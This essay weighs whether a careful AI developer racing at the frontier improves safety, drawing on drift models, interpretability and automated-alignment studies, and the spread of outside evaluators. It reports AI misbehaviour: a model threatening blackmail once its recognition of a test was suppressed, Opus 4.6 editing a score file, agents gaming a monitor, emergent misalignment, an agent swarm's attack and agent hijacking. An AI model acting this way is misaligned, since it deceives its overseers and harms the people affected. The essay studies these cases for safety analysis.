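Redirecting restoration effort is worse than cutting it, because the redirected effort also adds to the pressure. In general, a margin *M* under pressure *P* and restoration *R* lasts *M* / (*P* − *R*) years. If the company redirects an amount *x*, the margin lasts *M* / (*P* − *R* + 2*x*) years, because restoration falls by *x* and pressure rises by *x*. This assumes that each unit of redirected effort adds a whole unit of pressure. If it adds only half a unit, the margin lasts 8 years, which is still shorter than after a plain cut.

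A company with stronger safety work can also run out of margin. If it restores 2.2 units a year against a pressure of 2, its margin grows and it can continue indefinitely. Redirecting 0.5 units raises the pressure to 2.5 and cuts restoration to 1.7, so the company loses 0.8 units a year and runs out in twelve and a half years. The safety team's headcount might be the same in both cases, and an outsider who judged the company by its safety spending would see no difference.

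Real margins wouldn't run down this smoothly. Cook and Rasmussen describe how a hospital that fills all its beds loses the slack that normally absorbs small problems. In one case, a surgical team cancelled an operation after the patient was already under anaesthetic, because another patient had got worse and still needed the intensive care bed. A developer that schedules each training run to start as soon as the last one ends may have a similar problem. One awkward test result would threaten the whole schedule, and the person who found it would be under a lot of pressure to explain it away.

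### Spending one company's margin on everyone else's

Defenders of the racing argument can accept every number in the table and still object that it covers only one company. A company may reasonably give up some of its own safety margin if this restores more margin elsewhere. Rasmussen's model supports them on one point. He insisted that the safe limits for one decision-maker depend on what the others are doing, so even the most careful company is not very safe in a reckless industry.

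The three gains that defenders claim affect different parts of the model. Influence strengthens the counter-gradient inside other companies. If research yields methods that make powerful models easier to control, it moves the boundary outward for any developer that adopts them, although developers may then use up the extra room, as drivers did with better brakes. Pre-emption replaces the company nearest the front with one that has more margin. Any of these gains could justify a loss at the careful company.

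Suppose there are five developers, each with a margin of 10. The careful developer loses 0.5 units a year, as before, and the other four lose 1 unit each, for a total of 4.5. Now suppose the careful developer redirects its effort to influencing its rivals. Its own loss rises to 1.5 units a year, but each rival's loss falls to 0.7. The total falls to 4.3, so the industry as a whole is better off.

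But a catastrophe needs only one developer to cross the boundary. Before the change, the rivals would have been the first to run out of margin, after 10 years. Afterwards they last 14 years, but the careful company runs out in under 7, so the first accident comes sooner even though the total has improved. If the careful company starts with a margin of 30 instead, it lasts 20 years even after redirecting its effort, and the first crossing moves from 10 years to 14. So the defence can work if the company has margin to spare, but a company that can't see the boundary has no good way of knowing whether it does.

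The careful company also speeds up the field, which adds to the pressure on the same rivals. If the extra pressure is 0.2 units a year, subtracting it from the careful company's influence leaves each rival a gain of only 0.1, and the industry as a whole loses 5.1 units a year, more than it lost at the start.

Almost all the difficulty lies in measuring these quantities. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A developer can measure at least part of the loss at company level by counting the tests it dropped and the weeks it cut from a schedule. The gain occurs at system level, across all the developers, and nobody has the job of measuring it. Amodei says that people underestimate the effects of the race to the top because these effects are implicit and decentralized. That may be true, but the same qualities also make the effects easy to overestimate,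 especially for a company that would like them to be large.

His evidence is that recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates might cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rival about how much the practice matters to recruits. Even an accurate impression may not widen the safety margin, because a rival can become very interested in a practice and adopt its name while changing little about how it trains models.

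Analysts who study a single developer won't find the gain either. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies established methods of hazard analysis to an imaginary frontier company and treats the company's organizational boundary as the boundary of the system, which is a sensible way to keep the analysis manageable. If the company cut its testing to keep up with a rival, the analysis could record the cut as a weaker control, but it would leave out any improvement in the rival's behaviour. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun to admit, could have the same limitation, because each sees inside only one company. Somebody would still have to compare their findings across several companies.

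In Rasmussen's scheme that task falls most obviously to regulators and governments, but he did not assume they would do it. He mapped the conflicts behind several tanker and ferry accidents and found that in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition had neutralized the insurers and national administrations that were meant to check the shipowners. Shipowners also influenced the societies that certified their ships. This should worry both sides of the debate about racing, because it suggests that a careful company can't rely on someone above it to protect the industry, and that competition can also neutralize the people who might have told the company whether its sacrifice was doing any good.

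### Where the model fits badly

The model assumes that there is a boundary to find. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the usual definition of safety in safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. They contrast nuclear power, where engineers had clear thresholds for failure and understood the causes, with AI systems that are opaque, often unpredictable and liable to change. A naval architect can calculate how much weight will capsize a ferry, but a developer has no comparable way to calculate how little testing is too little for an AI model whose abilities it has not yet discovered.

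Rasmussen distinguished hazards by how people learn to control them. A company can track frequent, small accidents, such as injuries at work, by counting them and seeing whether the number falls. After occasional larger accidents, such as air crashes, engineers improve the design. Accidents on the scale of a nuclear meltdown do too much damage for operators to learn by having them, so operators need a reliable model that predicts how they could happen. The worst outcomes that AI developers fear would belong in this last group. But developers have no such model, and they often learn as aviation did, by fixing what went wrong last time. That approach works only if smaller accidents happen before the worst ones.

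The boundary also moves. Rasmussen mostly describes practice drifting toward it, though he knew that new technology could shift it. In AI, the boundary may move more than practice does. A procedure that was adequate for last year's model can be dangerously weak for this year's, even if everyone follows it perfectly. In the toy calculation, growing capability would reduce the margin every year regardless of the company's habits, and a developer that sped up the whole field would reduce its rivals' margin as well as its own.

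It is also unclear what AI companies are drifting from. Barkett and colleagues point out that none of the leading laboratories is much more than a decade old, whereas Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 before the MAX crashes. An old industry has a settled practice that makes departures noticeable, but a young one may have begun with very little safety margin, in which case "drift" wrongly implies that it started from a safe position.

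Other objections apply to drift in any industry. The explainer *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's warning that departures from procedure may be as common before good outcomes as before accidents. Investigators find them after an accident because that is when they look. Another researcher, Erik Hollnagel, argues that varied practice normally produces "a drift to success", as people learn to handle uncertainty. A developer that shortens a test might be reducing its safety margin, or might have learned that half the test was useless. Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence for a diagnosis like theirs exists only after the disaster. This is a serious weakness in the model as a guide for AI, but it is not a good reason to wait for that evidence.

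AI developers also know much more about this danger than ferry operators did. They employ large safety teams, publish essays about the risks of competition, and adopted the racing argument deliberately. That may help them notice when something is wrong. But a company that chooses a strategy deliberately can still drift while carrying it out, because the strategy doesn't settle daily decisions such as how many tests to skip.

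Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to make the boundary visible. If the boundary is both invisible and moving, that remedy becomes more valuable and much harder to carry out. For AI, it is largely a research task. Someone has to discover what new models can do, how they fail, and how much warning precedes a failure. If only a company at the frontier can do this research properly, then some of the safety margin it gives up for speed is exchanged for better knowledge of where the boundary is.

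## Does good safety research need frontier models?

In 2023 Anthropic called the need to do safety research on frontier systems "a major reason" for its existence. Besides the worry that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, it gave three arguments. Some safety methods, such as having AI models debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and failures change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can show this convincingly.

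Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, made the point more urgently in *The Checklist* (2024), which gave his own view and was not a company commitment. He wrote that until AI could replace people in any remote job, staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority", subject to the limits in Anthropic's safety policy. He thought the company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it ran short of computing power, botched a major training run or missed a change of method.

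Three claims are mixed together here:

- Safety research needs very capable models.
- Researchers have to work inside the company that built those models.
- That company has to lead, and can't follow some months behind.

The racing argument justifies leading on research grounds only if all three claims are true. Bowman wrote "close to the frontier", which is weaker than the third claim.

### Reading the words Claude doesn't say

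Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, most obviously requires more access than a customer has. Gurnee and colleagues presented a new interpretability method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in that state would alter the words the model later produces, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. They can use this average to translate the state into a short list of words that the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them.

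They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared on the list before the model answered. When they swapped the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the patterns for many concepts into the part their method picks out and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

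The method is useful for safety testing. In one staged scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails the executive. But *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's internal state as it read the emails, and that when researchers suppressed such words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognizing the test.

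Nobody could have done this research with ordinary chat access to Claude, but it could have been done on another model. Anthropic invited outside experts to assess the work, and their assessments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. He found that the method worked well with as few as ten short prompts. He was less sure that every detail would carry over to other models, and he thought that suppressing words in the blackmail test muddied the result, though he expected some real effect. His replication shows that the central result doesn't depend on owning the best model, but since he leads a team at another frontier developer,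 it doesn't show that a typical university group would have invented the method.

The work didn't depend on a new model either. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, about nine months before the paper, and Anthropic had built much stronger models in the meantime. Capability matters somewhat, since larger models tended to be better at holding a concept in mind on request. But the researchers could have done most of the work at a company some way behind the frontier.

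The exception is an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in its internal state. Only people with access to an unreleased model can find such a problem before customers do, so every developer should have skilled auditors with deep access, whether employees or embedded evaluators. But a company in fourth place can audit its own next model just as thoroughly, so the need for audits isn't a reason to be first.

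### Using AI to do the research

A frontier model can also be a research tool, and Bowman's plan relies heavily on this. He calls the period when AI matches human researchers "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". If safety work will soon depend on AI systems to do research, a company with the best systems has an advantage even when it experiments on small, old models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how far this has come. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, and read their scores before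 trying again. They had up to 48 hours. The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three quarters of its gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five tests, which is zero if the score on even one test does not improve. They also could not train the small model to copy a stronger one.

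The best method for each failure closed part of the gap, ranging from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

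That comparison favors the agents. They could revise their methods after seeing results, which the people couldn't do, and the winning method was the top scorer of about 150, so its score partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Their monitor also detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

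Outsiders could have done most of this research. Opus 4.8 was commercially available, and each agent used about $4 of it an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost at most $960 per failure, plus the cost of renting the chips that trained the small models. Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, so others can repeat the work. Older agents could do some of it too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. It is unclear how much the newer model improved on that, because the two projects used different tests.

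Only one part of the August study required an insider. In that part, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is close to the situation that matters most, in which a weaker AI helps align a stronger one. But the result covers only the ten failures the researchers measured, and they haven't tested whether the improvement lasts through extensive further training on other tasks.

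Having the best AI system to do research gives the smallest advantage on the problems where its help would matter most. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that on research tasks that people find hard to judge, an AI's errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Several AI systems that share the same training may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures with public tests. After an earlier round of automated research, Anthropic concluded that the key bottleneck was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measurements. In 2023, Kaplan said the bottleneck was access to frontier models. If it has moved, a lead over rivals helps safety research less than it did then, because better measurements mostly require careful thought about what to measure.

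### What outsiders found with purchased access

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a surprising safety result without working for a frontier developer. They paid to fine-tune GPT-4o, or train the finished model further, through OpenAI's commercial service. They used 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. Afterwards, the model gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as proposing that AI should enslave humanity or offering dangerous advice. It did this about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security.

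They named this effect emergent misalignment. GPT-4o was about nine months old at the time, and the researchers also found the effect, less strongly, in open-weight models. Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in a model with only half a billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI's researchers did valuable work following up the outsiders' original discovery. They used their inside access to find a pattern in GPT-4o that controlled much of the behaviour, and showed that a few hundred harmless training examples could largely reverse it.

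Anthropic argued in 2023 that purchased access was not enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) required a company to develop its own models. The emergent misalignment research is a clear counterexample for fine-tuning, and open-weight models have weakened the point about interpretability. But outsiders still depend on a developer's permission. OpenAI could stop selling fine-tuning at any time, and no outsider can buy access to a model that its developer has not released.

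| Work | Models under study | Did it need insiders? | Would models six months old have served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading unspoken words | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, about nine months old | For Claude, yes; the core result also holds on an open model | Yes |
| Audit of Opus 4.6 | Unreleased | Yes | No |
| Automated researchers, main study | Mainly small open models | No | Yes, though older agents might have done worse |
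| Automated researchers, early Opus 4.8 | Unreleased | Yes | Probably, to test the method |
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o, about nine months old, and open models | No | Yes |

Three projects are not a fair sample of safety research, because outsiders publish the work that outsiders can do and developers may keep some of their most sensitive findings private. Still, the evidence supports the claim about capable models fairly well, supports the claim about insiders for unreleased models, and gives little support to the claim about leading.

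The leader does get an early look at new dangers. If one first appears in its model in January and the nearest rival reaches the same capability in April, the leader has three extra months to study it. That could matter a lot if the danger is serious and the leader uses the time well. But the rest of the industry benefits only if the leader shares what it found, and a company three months behind that reads those findings loses very little by not being first.

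### Experiments on bacteria

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thinks the pause that Musk and others called for in a 2023 open letter made little sense at the time. He writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". His argument bears directly on what safety gained from Anthropic's place near the frontier that year.

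The remark supports the claim that research needs capable models. It is also plausible on the evidence above, since researchers who study a model that can't recognize a test won't learn much about models that behave well because they recognize tests.

But the comparison to bacteria weakens the case for having been at the frontier in 2023. If the best models of that year were like bacteria, a company a year behind would have been studying slightly simpler bacteria, and safety research would have lost little. Yet Anthropic warned in March 2023 that falling far behind would dramatically slow vital research. Both claims can be true only if research on the 2023 models was vital for reasons other than learning how they might deceive or resist people.

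There is some truth in that. By 2023 Anthropic's researchers had worked out how small parts of language models function, and had developed training methods that later work built on. Biologists likewise learned a great deal about heredity from bacteria, though bacteria couldn't teach them about complex emotions. But the more useful the models of 2023 were for safety research, the more a pause could have achieved, so emphasizing their usefulness too much would weaken Amodei's case against the pause.

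A better defence is that Anthropic had to compete in 2023 to have capable models in 2026. A company can't skip three years and then buy its way back, because it needs staff who know how to train large models and customers who pay for them. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns staying in business, and it doesn't show how close to the frontier the company had to be. A follower with decent products might also have kept its staff and customers.

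Amodei's view of today's models raises another difficulty for the case for leading. He calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety researchers already have more than enough to study, and the next model would add to their backlog. He roughly agrees, since he argues in the essay for slowing down. On his current account, research access is mainly a reason for a careful company to spend longer with the models it has, whereas it was once a reason to hurry toward more capable ones.

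### Learning from models that might fail suddenly

Research by scaling, in which a company builds a larger model and studies what goes wrong, has a more basic problem, which is that the company may create a dangerous ability before anyone can study it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large models differ from small ones in ways that include "sudden, unpredictable changes", and used this as an argument for working with large models. But if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, the first model that has one is also the first on which anybody can study it. The research may produce true findings, but the company has to take the risk before it understands it.

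Anthropic planned to start with models too weak to do harm. Its researchers would deliberately train traits such as deception into them, measure how those traits grew with model size, and try to forecast when they would become dangerous. They might also catch a model trying to deceive people before it was good at it. The plan is sensible, and the company said it would not do such research on models capable of serious harm. But the more successful this research is on small models, the less anyone needs frontier models to study these dangers.

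It also may not work for every failure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no tests because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a plausible example, since Amodei describes a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Researchers could hardly have predicted that from experiments on one small model. People learned of it when it happened, and Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

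Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, years of encouraging experiments would not show that the next model was safe. The usual reply is that someone else will build the next model anyway, so careful people should be at the frontier when it fails. That may be right, but the argument then depends on powerful AI being inevitable rather than on the value of the research.

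### How much of the access goes to safety

Access to frontier models lowers risk only if people use it for safety research, so the share of a developer's effort that goes to safety matters. Good figures are scarce. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he gives no number. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to research on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, had never received that share.

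Even a published figure for safety spending would be hard to interpret. Anthropic divides its research into work that makes models more capable, work that trains them to behave better, and work that checks whether the training succeeded. It acknowledges a long debate over whether the second kind counts as safety research, since better-behaved models also sell better. Anthropic believes it does, and also says that its capabilities work produces the models its safety researchers study. By that reasoning, a company could describe much of the cost of its next training run as spending on safety. A more informative figure would be the computing power and staff time spent checking whether the training succeeded, since that work is the least likely to help sell the model and the most likely to delay its release.

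## Does a careful developer at the front make its rivals more careful?

However much a developer spends on safety, it protects the public only from its own models unless other companies change too. In his November essay Amodei describes four ways in which a careful company changes them:

- Rivals adopt safety techniques that the careful company publishes.
- Recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice decided them.
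- Customers and the press reward good practice, though he claims only that this happens "sometimes".
- Detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the industry.

As his footnote concedes, a company can do all this from behind too, though less powerfully.

Of the ways to influence rivals, publishing techniques depends least on having a lead, because a rival's engineers can check for themselves whether a method works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did this when he reproduced Anthropic's interpretability result on an open model. OpenAI's researchers likewise followed up on emergent misalignment, which people with no frontier model had discovered.

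A lead probably helps more with attracting recruits, since many researchers want to work on the best models. But recruits who came for the models or the pay can't cite a responsible practice as their reason for joining, so the recruits rivals hear from are a selected group.

Customers mostly reward safety that protects them. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger who uses the same model to design a virus, because that harm would fall on everyone. Customers are therefore likely to put the least pressure on developers to prevent the catastrophes that the racing argument is about.

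Risk reports work by giving critics something to criticize. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and to answers to more than two dozen questions. Mowshowitz values the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google publish, and often finds them embarrassing for the companies. But he doesn't know how anyone could write reporting requirements that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

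### When it pays to follow

Rivals don't have to admire a practice to adopt it, but they do need a reason. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company might prefer that all take care but each is tempted to let the others bear the cost. They argue that a company is more likely to cooperate when:

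- it trusts the others to do the same;
- it gains a lot if everyone cooperates;
- it loses little if it cooperates alone;
- it gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation;
- it would suffer badly if nobody cooperated.

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Two companies are deciding whether to let outside evaluators in. Each gains 3 points if both do and 0 if neither does. If only one opens up, it loses 4 points because it reveals secrets and slows down, while its rival gains 2. Let *p* be the chance that the rival opens up. Opening up is then worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4, on average, and staying closed is worth 2*p*. Opening up is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.8.

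Suppose a careful company goes first, and everyone sees that letting in evaluators harms it much less than they had feared. If the loss from opening up alone is 1 point instead of 4, the threshold falls to 0.5. This is a decent model of what Amodei means by showing that responsible practices are possible. But if a company that stays closed while its rival opens up gains 4 points, opening up is never the better choice, however much it trusts the rival. Example alone can't solve that problem, because trusting the rival to open up makes it more attractive to stay closed and exploit it.

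A lead makes it less risky for a company to adopt a safety practice first, since a company three months ahead can lose a month and still be ahead. But it also makes the company behind more tempted not to follow, because it can use that month to catch up. Practices that require little sacrifice will therefore probably spread quickly from a leader, while those that slow development or reveal secrets will probably spread slowly or in a weaker form.

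### Safety policies after September 2023

Anthropic pledged in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy not to release models above certain capability levels until it had developed strong enough safeguards. TIME reported that Amodei hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

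The timing and design both fit Amodei's account. OpenAI also links measured abilities to required safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

But governments were asking for much the same thing. Britain asked developers to publish their safety policies before its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), which described its framework, answered a request from an American standards agency that followed from a presidential order. Anthropic may have influenced these governments too, since officials can more easily ask for something a company has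 already done. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic causing the spread, speeding it up by a few months, or being the first to respond to pressure everyone felt.

It is clearer that Anthropic didn't need to lead for its practices to spread. TIME described the company as the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the frontier developers. OpenAI published its framework about three months before Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model of its day. So the best-known case of a practice spreading from Anthropic happened while Anthropic was behind. That is good evidence for Amodei's footnote, but it doesn't show how much a lead would have helped.

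The format of these policies spread more reliably than their content. In February 2024, OpenAI's framework tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework, made long-range autonomy a subject for research, and tracked AI self-improvement separately. Some of this was defensible, because persuasion is hard to test before release. But TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. A company can later rewrite a safety policy it copied, and Anthropic, which wrote the original, removed its own pledge to pause in February 2026.

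### Embedded evaluators

Giving outsiders access is a harder test of a developer's influence on its rivals, because it exposes secrets. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and called for formal arrangements with access commitments. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment.

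The speed of Altman's reply is the best evidence in this debate that one developer's announcement can influence another. He was answering a public challenge, which he could hardly ignore when it came from a close competitor. He replied within a day, too soon for recruits to have carried the message or for customers to have changed suppliers. A small company's pledge might have received no reply, so this supports staying near the front, though not being first.

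Both companies were also responding to the same event, the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei gave as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. METR had published an outline on 28 July of the access that outside investigators would need after such incidents. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spend six days on site investigating the attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) Six days is far short of continuing access, but OpenAI allowed the visit before Amodei made his pledge.

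Anthropic also needed some pushing. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. It also cited a source who said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

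The next day, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR's six-person team had started work. The team has office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explained that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

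Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and it needs approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced partnerships with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. The terms below come from the companies' announcements, as reported by Reuters, Mother Jones and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

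| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No model architecture, customer data or privileged material; redactions it can dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it meets |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
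| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are real investigations by competent people, and some cover matters that no outsider had examined before. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first duty on Amodei's list. Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the autumn, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised it.

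OpenAI had fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after a dispute about contact with an outside safety researcher. The company told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). The three dispute its account. Whoever is right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

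Anthropic and OpenAI have at least one of the better terms in common. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and OpenAI agreed that its evaluator could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that right as essential to the pilot. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, but the evaluators' own bargaining could explain both agreements, since METR had publicly asked for such openness the day before Anthropic's announcement.

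### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's pledge, President Trump and six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

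On paper, outside evaluation had gone from one company's pledge to an industry commitment in under three weeks. Amodei describes the Accord as advocating steps similar to his own, but the signatories promised less than he had. They agreed to have an outsider assess whether their controls worked, but didn't promise ongoing or employee-like access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Accord isn't legally enforceable, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

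The weaker standard may have made it easier to abandon the stronger one. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said their work supported its commitments under the Accord but did not mention Altman's promise to match Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly did what it had agreed to at the White House and clearly did less than Altman had promised. If a government turns a leader's practice into an official minimum, rivals can point to the minimum when someone asks why they don't do more.

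Pressures other than Anthropic's example could also explain the Accord. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and the signatories specifically promised to prevent unintended hacking. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies after the agents' break-ins. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Companies under this much pressure would probably have accepted some outside scrutiny even without Anthropic's example.

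Government testing was not new either. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a Claude model before its release in 2024, and the American institute had voluntary agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by September 2025, American government testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They combined these with a trick for hijacking the agent, and their attack succeeded about half the time. This shows how useful outside testing can be even when no developer has set an example for another. Anthropic's own contribution was to offer outsiders a continuing view of the company's conduct, and so far that is the part OpenAI has copied least.

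### From company practice to law

A law can bind companies that wouldn't follow another developer's example. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025, after Anthropic endorsed it. In his June essay, Amodei noted that California and New York law already required developers to publish a safety framework and reports on the capabilities and risks of their frontier models. The largest developers were doing roughly this before it was required, so SB 53 comes closest to the sequence he had hoped for in 2024, in which a company adopts a practice, rivals follow and a legislature makes it compulsory.

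It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused. Legislators had been working on the problem for years, and they could have required published frameworks without a company to copy. Still, a bill is easier to pass when companies can't claim that compliance is impossible, and a developer's endorsement weakens the objection that safety rules would ruin the industry. A developer needs a working business and some credibility to have either effect, but it doesn't need the best model.

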